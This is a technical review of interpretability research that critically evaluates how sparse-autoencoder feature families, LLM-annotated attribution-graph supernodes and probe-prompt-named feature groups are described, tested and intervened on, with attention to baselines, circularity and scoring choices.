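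For the test, the researchers sample abstracts that strongly activate the child features. GPT-4o reads the family's description and predicts whether each test abstract would activate the superfeature. The researchers then compare these predictions with the real activations using a Pearson correlation and an F1 score.

Strong activations make the test easier. The single-feature test used a random sample of activating abstracts, including those that activated the feature only weakly. A family description could fit the abstracts that most strongly activate each child feature and still be wrong about the rest, and the score wouldn't show it. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their automated procedure doesn't use the full range of activations.

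It's also unclear whether all the test abstracts were new. GPT-4o wrote each child feature's description from the five abstracts that activated it most strongly, and the family test also draws on strongly activating abstracts. The researchers don't mention excluding the abstracts used for the descriptions, so some may have reappeared in the test and raised the score.

It is also unclear how the researchers treated abstracts that activate the parent but none of its children. In the invented family, at least 380 of the 1,000 galaxy abstracts are like this, because the children share at most 620 abstracts with the parent. A judge given the description "galaxies" would accept all of them. The researchers sampled positives from the children's activations, so they could have counted these abstracts as negatives, counted them as positives or left them out. Counting them as negatives would lower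 the score of an accurate description of the parent.

### How well the descriptions did

The table gives the results for families in all six SAEs.

| Field | SAE | Features per family | F1 | Pearson correlation | Features in a "clean" family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | SAE16 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | SAE32 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | SAE64 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 24% |
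| Machine learning | SAE16 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 23% |
| Machine learning | SAE32 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Machine learning | SAE64 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 41% |

O'Neill and colleagues call these values means in the text but medians, unless otherwise noted, in the table's caption. The caption is more specific and is probably right. If so, half of the families score below the reported values, and the table doesn't show how far below, since a few very low scores would lower a mean but hardly change a median.

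The correlations are easier to interpret than F1. Suppose half the test abstracts activate the family, and the judge is always fully confident and is wrong equally often on abstracts that activate the family and those that don't. A correlation of 0.60 then means the judge is right 80% of the time, and 0.76 means 88%. On the same test, a judge that accepts every abstract would have an F1 of 0.67, close to the machine-learning result of 0.73. But its answers would have no correlation with the truth, so the machine-learning results are clearly better than accepting everything.

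The last column is ambiguous. The caption defines a clean family as one with an F1 and a Pearson correlation of at least 0.8, the same thresholds used to admit single features. The median machine-learning feature had a correlation of 0.71 or less, so at most half of the features could enter any family. If 41% of all features in the machine-learning SAE64 belonged to families whose own descriptions met both thresholds, they would make up at least 82% of the eligible features, which is hard to reconcile with a median family correlation of 0.71. The percentages may be shares of the eligible features only, or "clean" may refer to the members' scores. On any of these readings, most features in every SAE are outside a clean family.

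### Families compared with single features

The median correlation for single features was between 0.85 and 0.98 in astrophysics and between 0.65 and 0.71 in machine learning. For families, it was between 0.70 and 0.76 in astrophysics and between 0.59 and 0.71 in machine learning. On a simple comparison, grouping seems to reduce accuracy a lot in astrophysics and little or not at all in machine learning.

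The comparison is flawed because the single-feature medians cover all features, whereas families contain only features with correlations of at least 0.8. This matters most in machine learning, where the features in families score much higher than the typical feature. Single-feature scores rose as the SAEs got smaller, so the median of 0.65 probably belongs to SAE64, where the median family scored 0.71. The family score is higher, but every feature in a family scored at least 0.8 with its own description.

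Comparing families with that threshold gives more consistent results, since all six family medians are below 0.8. By this measure, replacing several descriptions with one loses some information in both fields. The size of the loss is uncertain because luck raised the members' scores in the six-abstract tests, so part of the apparent drop would have occurred even if the researchers had retested the same single-feature descriptions.

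The family descriptions also had a stronger judge, GPT-4o, while GPT-4o-mini judged the single-feature ones. O'Neill and colleagues had tested the effect of the judge on 50 random features from the astrophysics SAE64. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge lowered the correlations considerably, while changing which of the two wrote the descriptions made little difference. They didn't report the same comparison for GPT-4o-mini, but using a stronger judge and strongly activating abstracts should have raised the family scores above what the single-feature procedure would have given.

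A fair comparison would test the family's description and the members' own descriptions with the same judge and the same new abstracts. For each abstract, the judge would first decide whether the family's description fits, then whether any of the members' descriptions does. The difference between the two scores would show how much predictions worsen when one description is used for the whole family.

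### Do the families form separate blocks?

O'Neill and colleagues also tested the families without using descriptions. If one lists all features in a square table of co-activations and puts the members of each family next to one another, the large values should form blocks along the diagonal. The researchers made one such table from the co-activation values $C$, and another that also takes activation strength into account:

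$$D_{ij} = \sum_k h_{k,i}h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on abstract $k$, so an abstract adds to the sum only if both features are active on it. The following ratios compare the values inside the blocks with those outside them:

| Field | SAE | Inside/outside ratio for co-activation | Inside/outside ratio weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | SAE16 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
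| Astrophysics | SAE32 | 4.72 | 5.87 |
| Astrophysics | SAE64 | 2.00 | 3.05 |
| Machine learning | SAE16 | 8.35 | 0.89 |
| Machine learning | SAE32 | 7.33 | 1.07 |
| Machine learning | SAE64 | 1.78 | 2.57 |

The co-activation ratios are all above 1, but this is weak evidence that the families are real, because the researchers used the same numbers to link features into families. The strength-weighted ratio is a slightly more independent check, and it doesn't support the families in the two smaller machine-learning SAEs. In SAE16 the ratio is 0.89, so pairs within a family have lower values than pairs from different families. One possible reason is that the formula for $D$ doesn't divide by frequency, so pairs of very common features in different families could dominate the result.

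A similar problem affects the ratio of parent–child co-activation to co-activation among the children, which was about 11 in two of the astrophysics SAEs. A frequent feature co-activates more with every other feature. In the invented galaxy family, the parent shares 155 abstracts with the average child, and the average pair of children shares about 26, for a ratio of 6.0. If all five features activated independently, their frequencies alone would produce a ratio of about 4.9. The published ratios would be more informative if they were reported with the values expected by chance.

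The ratio only weakly predicts how well a family can be described. Its rank correlation with family interpretability was 0.22, so a family's rank on one measure explains about 5% of the variance in its rank on the other. The medians fit this weak relationship, since in machine learning SAE64 had the lowest ratio of the three SAEs, 1.2, but the best family descriptions.

O'Neill and colleagues also checked the geometry of the features in two ways. First, they ran the abstracts through the SAE with every feature outside a given family removed, then plotted the results in a few dimensions. For the three families they show, many points lay along straight lines, and the abstracts on each line activated only one member of the family. The members therefore look like separate directions rather than parts of one curved shape, such as the circle a model might use for days of the week. Second, they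 looked for clusters among the decoder directions and found no meaningful ones. The families reflect which features are active together, so researchers who grouped features by direction might get quite different groups.

### Families with no shared meaning

O'Neill and colleagues show examples of families that scored high and low on the prediction test, and conclude that the low-scoring ones are "mostly spurious" and that short descriptions can't explain them. A natural explanation for the low scores is that the procedure linked features that activate together for some reason other than a common topic. Bad descriptions of the individual features are unlikely to be the main cause, since every feature in a family had to pass the single-feature filter.

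The researchers don't say how many families are spurious. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use family descriptions as an index to an SAE, because the construction procedure doesn't flag spurious families. GPT-4o describes them as fluently as the others, so they can be identified only by their prediction scores.

O'Neill and colleagues also found similar wording without similar meaning when they compared SAEs from the two fields. They found ten pairs of easily described features whose directions were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but whose topics were largely unrelated. One pair was "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in astrophysics and "Subgraphs and their representations" in machine learning. The pairs suggest that the embedding model places some texts together because their words look alike, though the pairs aren't feature families.

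### Missing comparisons

Each published family score pools all the children, so a child that the family's description misses entirely could go unnoticed. The charts of high- and low-scoring families include a score for each member, but it rates the member's own description, not the family's.

The ambiguous sampling rule makes this worse. O'Neill and colleagues sampled "uniformly" across all activations of the children, which could mean that each activation or each child had an equal chance of being picked. In the galaxy family, "galactic bars" would contribute about 12% of the positive abstracts under the first reading and 25% under the second. As the food website example showed, such a choice can change F1 considerably.

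The paper also doesn't give the source or number of the negative abstracts in the family test. If they are random abstracts from the same field, which would be the obvious choice, the judge could score very well on a balanced test and still have poor precision on the whole collection. For example, a family of six average SAE16 features that never activate on the same abstract would be active on about 3% of abstracts. If the judge accepts 90% of those and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest, about 23% of the abstracts it accepts activate the family.

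The most important omission is a baseline of random families. Researchers could draw six admitted features at random, have GPT-4o describe them together and run the same test. The random groups might score surprisingly well, because the test doesn't require the description to name a shared property. "Pulsars, dark matter and solar flares" could be an accurate description of three unrelated features. O'Neill and colleagues print their prompts for single features but not the one for families, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o was allowed to write lists like this. A family F1 of 0.86 would be much less impressive if random groups scored 0.75 than if they scored 0.50.

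A second useful baseline would be the parent's description. GPT-4o's superfeature description may often do little more than repeat it, since the parent is supposed to be the general concept the children share. If the parent's description predicts the children's activations equally well, writing a superfeature description adds nothing.

The closest thing to such a control is an experiment with the eight features of the "Machine Learning" family. O'Neill and colleagues replaced each feature's description with that of the most similar feature in the machine-learning SAE and repeated the single-feature test. On average, F1 fell by 0.06 and the Pearson correlation by 0.07. Nearly all the loss came from two features. "Deep learning" lost 0.20 in F1 when its description became "CNNs and Applications", which names only one type of deep network. "Automation and Machine Learning" lost 0.25 in F1 and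 0.47 in correlation when its description became "Automation in computational processes", which doesn't mention machine learning. Most of the other replacements were near-synonyms, so it isn't surprising that they did no harm. The experiment shows that the test can sometimes detect a description of the wrong breadth. Swapping descriptions between families would show whether it can also do so for groups.

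Later versions of the work don't appear to fill these gaps. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) presented the families and their block structure in a workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*. Another workshop paper, *Towards Interpretable Scientific Foundation Models*, presents the families as a way to find related scientific concepts. Neither abstract mentions scores for individual children or a comparison with random families. Other researchers could produce both, because the team released its embeddings, feature descriptions and SAEs. The model card, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientific Paper Embeddings*, lists four settings for the number of active features and five dictionary sizes, so they could also check whether the results depend on the three SAEs in the study.

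The family test doesn't appear to have a published replication, but two 2026 papers bear on the assumption that features form trees. *Tree SAE* presents an SAE that learns links between parent and child features. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, the pattern O'Neill and colleagues expected but mostly didn't find in machine learning. The evidence that these trees make sense to a reader is a handful of examples, such as a branch that separates company names from a more general feature.

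*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a child feature with three parents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which is a reason to doubt that one parent is always sufficient. All three parents are active together on over nine tenths of the positions where the child is active, and the combination identifies the child much more specifically than any one parent does. If the parents are also linked to one another, a maximum spanning tree can't keep all the links among the four features, because some would close loops. The child is active on only 11%, 38% and 5% of the positions that activate the three parents, so it would be a small part of some of the resulting families. A description that fits the parent well could easily omit what makes the child different.

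## Matching descriptions to members and texts: groups in attribution graphs

The arXiv study did not compare its feature families with random groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, by Patel, Zhang and Hu, did so for supernodes and also included groups made by people. A language model sorted the features of an attribution graph into groups and wrote one description per group. A judge model then used each description to pick out a member feature and texts that activate the members. The automatic groups scored much higher than the human ones on member features (93.4% against 66.6%) but only slightly higher on texts (83.2% against 81.8%). The result on texts is more informative, because the test on member features involves no texts and its design probably favours the automatic groups.

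### The human groups

Patel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B using the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. They took their human-made groups from 15 graphs that come with the *circuit-tracer* software library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The prompts are short, and some are closely related. Three ask which sport Michael Jordan plays, in English, French and Spanish, and another three are analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: US:". The 15 graphs cover about seven kinds of task.

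Each feature node in such a graph is one feature at one token position. Hanna and colleagues made four groups in their graph for the Spanish Michael Jordan prompt: "sports" with five nodes, "play" with five, "basketball" with six and "Spanish / non-English text" with thirteen. Two of the features appear twice because each is active at two positions.

People who annotate graphs look at more than the texts that activate each feature. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) group features that have related meanings and play a similar role in the graph. A feature's role depends on which other features it affects, so two features that activate on similar texts can end up in different groups. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

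### How the pipeline forms a group

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, does every step. It first describes each feature using five texts that activate it, with the activating tokens marked, and the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It is also given the prompt, but may use it only to resolve ambiguities. Each description is a label of one to five words, usually with a brief elaboration.

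The labels follow a convention from *Circuit Tracing*, in which "say X" marks a feature that promotes X as the next token. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", GPT-5 mini labelled one feature "Dallas (city)" because it activates on mentions of Dallas. It labelled another "say capital city" because it activates on words like "in" and "from" before place names and promotes tokens such as "Beijing". It labelled a third "capital (economics)" because its texts are about loans and capital markets, even though "capital" in the prompt means a city.

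GPT-5 mini groups the features in three phases. It first reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output, proposes groups and names them. It then goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and either adds each one to a group or leaves it ungrouped. It can also start a new group in this phase, but is instructed to do so rarely. Finally, it reviews all the groupings, renames unclear groups, merges equivalent ones, moves misplaced features and drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the answer.

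GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens in every phase. Patel and colleagues instruct it to keep "say X" features separate from features for X itself and to leave out nearly all features for grammar and punctuation. On the Dallas prompt, features for Texas and for Texan cities could form one group, but "say capital city" would need a separate one. "Capital (economics)" reflects the wrong sense of "capital" for this prompt, so GPT-5 mini might put it in a group called "capital (general)" in the last phase.

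GPT-5 mini has no information about a feature's layer, its token position or its effects on other features. Other researchers have tried to use such information. For example, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons on their attribution profiles, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares features' responses to extra prompts. The simpler method with GPT-5 mini is cheap. It costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585, the typical size at the pruning level Patel and colleagues used for the human comparison.

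To test a group, they have a language model read its members' descriptions and write a single description from them. Using this method for the automatic, human and random groups makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves the labels that people wrote untested. A human group's score reflects how well a machine-written description fits the features that a person put together.

### Two matching tests

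Patel and colleagues call their tests feature detection and text detection. These tests differ from the detection test for single features, so "member matching" and "text matching" are clearer names.

In **member matching**, the judge gets the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to a member of the group. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

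In **text matching**, the judge gets the group's description and ten texts with their activating tokens marked. Five of the texts strongly activate members of the group, and the other five strongly activate features outside it. The judge is told that exactly five belong to the group and has to pick them. Random picks would include 2.5 of the right texts on average, a score of 50%.

Since the judge must always pick five texts, it wrongly accepts one text for every member text it misses. Precision and recall are therefore equal, and the score doesn't show whether a description is too narrow or too broad. In the food website example, the five member texts might be two about bread, two about cakes and one about pastry. The description "bread" is too narrow. A judge using it would pick the two bread texts and guess the other three from the remaining eight, for an expected score of about 63%. "Recipes"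 is too broad, because it fits all five member texts but also four in nine of the non-activating texts. If the wrong texts were drawn from the non-activating texts, its expected score would be fairly similar, at about 71%.

In both tests, the wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same pruned graph. Patel and colleagues run each question with five random seeds, average the results over the groups in each graph, and then average over the 15 graphs. A group's weight in the average therefore doesn't depend on how many members it has.

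### The scores

The pipeline can also stop after a set number of features, such as the 50 or 100 most influential, which matters because the full run produces much larger groups than people make.

| Groups | Member matching | Text matching | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
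| Pipeline, top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 150 | 82.8% | 84.2% | 68.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Pipeline, top 200 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Pipeline, all features, no third phase | 92.3% | 82.1% | 250.1 | 11.1 | 24.3 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – | – |

The most solid finding is that on text matching, the human groups and the full pipeline's groups both score more than 27 points above the random groups, so their descriptions capture something that an arbitrary collection of features in the same graph doesn't have. The random groups still beat guessing on member matching, probably in part because the language model wrote each group's description from its members' descriptions, and the correct option is one of these. Some of its wording can survive in the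 group's description even if the members have nothing in common.

Human groups are closest in size to those from the top 50 and top 100 features. In these two rows, the pipeline leads by 14 and 17 points on member matching. On text matching, it trails by 0.1 points in one row and leads by 0.3 in the other.

Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges:

| Judge | Member matching: human | Member matching: full pipeline | Text matching: human | Text matching: full pipeline | Text matching: random |
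|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.6% | 93.4% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 93.3% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 54.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 84.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 50.3% |

The human groups score slightly higher on texts with both of these judges, and also with GPT-5 mini when only groups of at least four features are counted (82.9% against 81.8%). Differences of about a point on 15 graphs are too small to rank the methods. Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the human ones or slightly more so. The text scores support "as interpretable", but almost all the evidence for "more" comes from member matching.

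### Why the lead on member matching is so large

Circularity is probably part of the explanation. The pipeline sorts features by their descriptions, a language model writes the group's description from those same descriptions, and the judge then matches the two. The judge can easily match any feature whose description resembles the others in its group. People group features partly by their role in the graph, so their groups are bound to contain members whose descriptions have less in common. This explanation is inferred from the test's design, and Patel and colleagues don't examine it. Changing the judge doesn't remove the problem, because every judge works with the same descriptions.

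The wrong options offer a better explanation than circularity alone for why the score rises from 81.9% for the top 200 features to 93.4% for all of them. After the full run, the ungrouped features are ones that GPT-5 mini has considered and rejected. After a shorter run, they presumably also include hundreds that it hasn't considered, some of which would fit the groups well. A judge could then pick a good match and still get the question wrong. The third phase isn't the cause of the rise, since the full run scores 92.3% without it.

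A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large enough to explain the drop in score. The full run groups about 208 features per graph, and the top-50 run groups about 27. In a graph of 585 features, about 180 of the 558 left ungrouped in the top-50 run, or one in three, could therefore be grouped. If these are spread evenly over eight groups, about 30% of the member-matching questions would include at least one wrong option that belongs to the same group as the right one. If the judge chose at random among the equally good options, its score would fall from 93.4% to about 79%. The observed score is 80.8%. For the top 200 features, the same calculation gives 82%, and the observed score is 81.9%.

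The human groups have the same disadvantage, since people grouped only about 34 features per graph. By the same calculation they should also score about 79%, but they scored 66.6%. On these assumptions, roughly half of the 27-point gap comes from wrong options that also fit the description, and the rest from differences between the groups, probably including the circularity.

Text matching is less sensitive to this problem. If a wrong text happens to fit, the judge usually gets one text out of five wrong, whereas a wrong description that fits can make it miss the whole question. By the same calculation, the top-50 run would lose only about three points on texts. Scores for good groups also have less room to differ. When Patel and colleagues tested single features, each with its own description, the judge got 85.4% of the texts right, so group scores of 82% or 83% are close to what more specific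 descriptions achieve.

The comparison between people and the pipeline would be much fairer if Patel and colleagues drew the wrong options only from features that neither the annotators nor the full pipeline had grouped. They could also reduce the circularity by writing the group descriptions from texts instead of from the descriptions that the pipeline used for grouping.

### What the wrong options leave out

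Features from the same graph make better wrong options than features from the whole transcoder. The graph's features are all active on the prompt and remain after pruning, so the judge can't succeed just by recognising the prompt's general topic. If the description "Texas" distinguishes a group's members from other features that influence the answer "Austin", it is useful for reading that graph.

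But the wrong options include few of the hardest cases. They never include features from other groups, so the judge doesn't have to distinguish members of a Texas group from features for neighbouring states if those features have their own group. After the full run, the ungrouped features also include most of those for grammar and punctuation, and a text with a comma marked should be easy to tell from one with "Dallas" marked. A harder test would draw the wrong options from the most similar other group in the graph.

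The tests also provide little evidence about precision on ordinary text, because Patel and colleagues don't add hard negatives. In text matching, every wrong text strongly activates some other feature in the graph.

As in the arXiv study, there are no scores for individual members under the group's description. Each text-matching question contains only five member texts, while the average group in the full run has 26 members.

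Features outside the groups make up nearly two thirds of a typical graph in the full run, and they don't need to fit any description. Leaving features out is often sensible, since many do little that a reader would care about, but it also makes high scores easier to reach. The third phase removes another 43 features per graph from the groups, and both scores rise by 1.1 points.

### Group descriptions compared with single descriptions

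Patel and colleagues also scored the descriptions of single features, which gives a rough idea of how much detail a group description loses. The text-matching test was the same, with five texts from the feature and five from other features. The judge got 85.4% right, compared with 83.2% for group descriptions from the full run. Replacing about 26 descriptions with one therefore seems to lower accuracy by only about two points.

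The real loss from grouping is probably larger, because the test for groups is easier. Its wrong texts come only from ungrouped features, whereas those for single features come from "other features", which could include similar ones in the same group. As in the arXiv study, the describing model may also have already read some of the test texts, which could raise both scores.

For single features, a more demanding test replaced member matching. The judge read a feature's activating texts and promoted tokens, then picked its description from ten candidates. It was right 79.9% of the time and chose another feature's description in the remaining cases, about one in five. Some of these errors may have occurred because the two descriptions were nearly interchangeable, and others because the feature's own description was poor.

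Member matching can't detect a poor description of a feature. Suppose a feature activates on cities all over the world, but the five texts given to GPT-5 mini happen to be about Houston and Dallas. GPT-5 mini calls it "Texan cities" and puts it in the Texas group. The judge reads "Texas", picks "Texan cities" from the ten options and is scored as correct. Only a test with new texts would reveal the mistake. One feature in the paper would be easy to misread this way. It activates on cities including New York, Mumbai and Chicago, but GPT-5 mini correctly described it as a list of cities.

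### Looking for a known intermediate step

Researchers can also test labels against what they expect to find in a graph. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. A model that answers in two steps first identifies the state or country and then recalls its capital, so they searched each graph for a group named after that state or country. They matched the names automatically and corrected the mistakes by hand.

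The pipeline produced the expected group on 97 of 100 prompts. Two of the other three graphs had a relevant feature that the pipeline left ungrouped, and the third had no relevant feature after pruning. A separate intervention experiment changed these groups' activations and measured the effect on the answer.

The 97 correct names are weaker evidence of faithful descriptions than they seem, because GPT-5 mini reads the prompt while it forms the groups. It surely knows that Dallas is in Texas, so it could name a group "Texas" because Texas is the obvious missing step. The instructions guard against this by requiring names to come from the members' descriptions. A good control would keep the Dallas prompt, swap in feature descriptions from an unrelated prompt, and check whether the model still produced a Texas group.

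The pipeline grouped only 21.6% of the ordinary MLP neurons in the attribution graphs, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons have no clear concept. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a Vermont group and the neuron graph didn't. Unlike a misleading label, a missing group is at least visible to a reader.

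Misleading labels become a bigger problem when nobody checks the features behind them. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was from its group names and a sample of feature descriptions. They then reviewed ten graphs by hand and found two interesting ones. In one, river features were active on "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which mentions no water. The model predicted "Fork" and, when they let it continue, wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This continuation supported the labels, but an interesting graph with vague labels would probably not have reached manual review.

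### Arithmetic: good scores for uninformative labels

Patel and colleagues worried that labels might often be too vague to be useful, so they ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers. They already had an idea of what a useful set of labels would contain, citing Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a language model adds along two parallel paths, one that works out single digits exactly and one that estimates the rough size of the answer.

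The labels showed almost none of this. For 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the groups had names such as "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model sorted all 1,885 group names into four categories:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number the model might output | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
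| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The finding about parallel paths comes from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Gemma 2 2B may not do addition in quite the same way. Even so, labels like "plus sign" are inadequate because they don't describe how the model reaches the answer.

Patel and colleagues then ran the matching tests on 20 of the arithmetic graphs:

| Test | 15 reference graphs | 20 arithmetic graphs | Guessing |
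|---|---|---|---|
| Member matching, groups | 93.4% | 87% | 10% |
| Text matching, groups | 83.2% | 70% | 50% |
| Picking a single feature's description | 79.9% | 73% | 10% |
| Text matching, single features | 85.4% | 81% | 50% |

They conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent but don't always show whether it reveals anything useful. That is clearly true of member matching, which fell by only six points. A group of features all described as "digits" is coherent, and a judge will easily find another "digits" description among ten options.

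The text-matching scores alone gave some reason to distrust these group descriptions, although higher scores wouldn't have made "digits" a good account of addition. The judge found only 3.5 of the five member texts on average, compared with 4.2 on the reference graphs. The gap between the scores of the features' own descriptions and those of the group descriptions also grew from two points to eleven, so the group descriptions omitted details that the features' own descriptions contained.

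The feature descriptions may already have lacked much of the useful information before the features were grouped. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a 2025 overview from several research groups, report that attribution graphs for addition contain "lookup table features" for particular combinations of inputs. For 114 + 405, one such feature might be labelled "ends in 4 plus ends in 5". But each description is based on the five texts in a general collection that the feature responds to most strongly, and digits in such a collection often occur in years and prices. A language model has little chance of working out from these texts which pair of digits the feature responds to. It would have a much better chance with addition problems.

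Patel and colleagues think that describing features and then grouping the descriptions could still work for arithmetic if they improved both steps. They also note as limits that they studied only one model and one set of transcoders on a few kinds of task, and used only GPT-5 mini to describe and group the features. The pipeline lacks information about layers, positions and connections, which is likely to matter especially for addition. In 114 + 405, the digit 4 is the last digit of the first number and the first digit of the second, so a reader can't tell from the description "digit 4" alone which one the model is using.

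## Intervening on a described group

Researchers intervene on a group of features to learn what the model does with it, which the matching tests can't show. They change the group's activations while the model is running and measure how the output changes. They can ablate the group, which removes its contribution, or amplify it, which increases its contribution.

For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the label "Texas" leads to two predictions. If researchers ablate the Texas group, the model should become less likely to answer "Austin". If they also add a California group, the model should answer "Sacramento". The second prediction is much harder to satisfy by accident, because many large disturbances make a model lose the right answer but few produce one particular wrong answer.

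Researchers have intervened on supernodes and feature families, and the groups mostly have the effects their labels suggest. The controls vary a lot in quality, though, and in one experiment two labels pointed in the wrong direction.

### Naming groups from probe prompts

The largest set of interventions comes from Birardi and Paulo's *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026). They study Gemma 2 2B using cross-layer transcoders with about 2.5 million features. From each attribution graph, they keep the features that together carry 95% of the influence on the output, usually 200 to 700 of them.

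A feature's activity on a single prompt is ambiguous. If a feature is active on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt, it might respond to the word "is", or it might promote whatever comes next. Birardi and Paulo therefore have a language model write four or five probe prompts that resemble the original but vary its content. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". They measure how strongly each feature responds to every token of every probe and condense the results into a Cross-Prompt Activation Signature. The signature includes how many different tokens the feature peaks on and whether these are function words such as "is" and "the" or content words such as "Texas".

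Fixed rules then turn the signature into a role and a name. The rules apply in order, and the first one that fits decides the role.

| Role | Main condition | How the feature gets its name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of the probes | That token, as in "Texas" |
| Say X | Peaks almost always on function words, and is in layer 7 or higher | The nearest content word, as in "Say (Austin)" |
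| Relationship | Is active across much of the probe, with no sharp peak | The content word with the highest activation, as in "(capital) related" |
| Concept | Peaks on several content words, or fits none of the rules above | The content word with the highest activation |

One feature in layer 20 shows why the probes help. Its activation is only 3.6 on "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the probes it reaches about 63 on "the" in "is the capital city", so the rules name it "Say (capital)". The name is reasonable, but it depends mostly on that one peak. The feature also reaches 26 on an "is" followed by "Austin" and 21 on a "the" followed by "seat of government".

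Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and features whose role or name is unstable across the probes are excluded. No language model writes the descriptions, so a group's description is often a single token. A reader can trace every name to a rule, but some names are odd. A feature that responds to Rhode Island ended up as "Island", and the graph for Huckleberry Finn has a group of 65 features called "uckleberry". Moving each of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features, although Birardi and Paulo didn't repeat the interventions with the altered thresholds.

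### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo test the groups on four kinds of question. The model has to name the capital of the state containing a given city (50 US states), the author of a fictional character (10 characters), the founder of the company behind a product (12 products), or the first name of a painting's artist (10 paintings). Each question involves an input, an intermediate step and an answer. For "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", the input is Fort Wayne, the intermediate step is Indiana and the answer is Indianapolis.

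An entity swap is meant to make the model answer one question as if it were another. To turn Indiana into Minnesota, the researchers run the Fort Wayne prompt, subtract twice the original contribution of the features in the Indiana groups, and add the features in the Minnesota groups at 20 times their original activation. In this example they changed only the state and capital groups, and the model's next token changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul". A swap from Nike to Tesla also worked well, with the model giving "Elon" a probability of 0.82 and going on to mention Tesla.

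A swap counts as a success if the short text that the model generates contains the new answer, or any word of it with at least three letters. It also counts if the first generated token is part of the answer. As Birardi and Paulo state it, this last rule has no minimum length, so "in" would count as a success for "Lincoln". They adopted this lenient scoring after checking by hand and finding that a stricter rule had rejected many correct answers, and they say they scored every control the same way.

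There are two main controls. The first replaces the labelled features with the same number of random ones, distributed over layers in the same way and drawn only from outside the groups that concern the question. If the random features worked equally well, the labels would add nothing. The second takes the most influential features from the same two attribution graphs until their total influence equals that of the labelled features. This control is useful because its features come from the right prompts, such as the Minnesota prompt. However, it usually changes fewer features than the labelled intervention, so the two differ in more than their labels.

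### How much depends on choosing the best attempt

The swaps succeeded for 72.8% of the pairs of states, 77.8% of the pairs of characters, 41.7% of the pairs of products and 18.9% of the pairs of paintings. Neither control reached 8% in any domain. But the labelled features had more chances. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried the input, intermediate and answer groups in all seven possible combinations, searched for a better amplification strength if the default of 20 failed, and kept the best result. The appendix makes it possible to separate these choices:

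| Features changed | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of group, strength 20 | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Intermediate and answer groups, strength 20 | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| Best combination for each pair, strength 20 | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| Best combination for each pair, with strength search | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
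| Random features, single sets, strength 20 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Random features, best of three sets, with strength search | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Most influential features, with strength search | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Choosing the combination affects the success rate far more than searching over strengths does. For US states, choosing the best combination for each pair raises the rate from 43.6% to 69.8%, and the search adds three points, bringing it to 72.8%. Because this choice requires knowing the right answer in advance, 72.8% is the share of pairs for which some combination works. Someone who had to pick one combination for all states could expect a success rate of about 44%.

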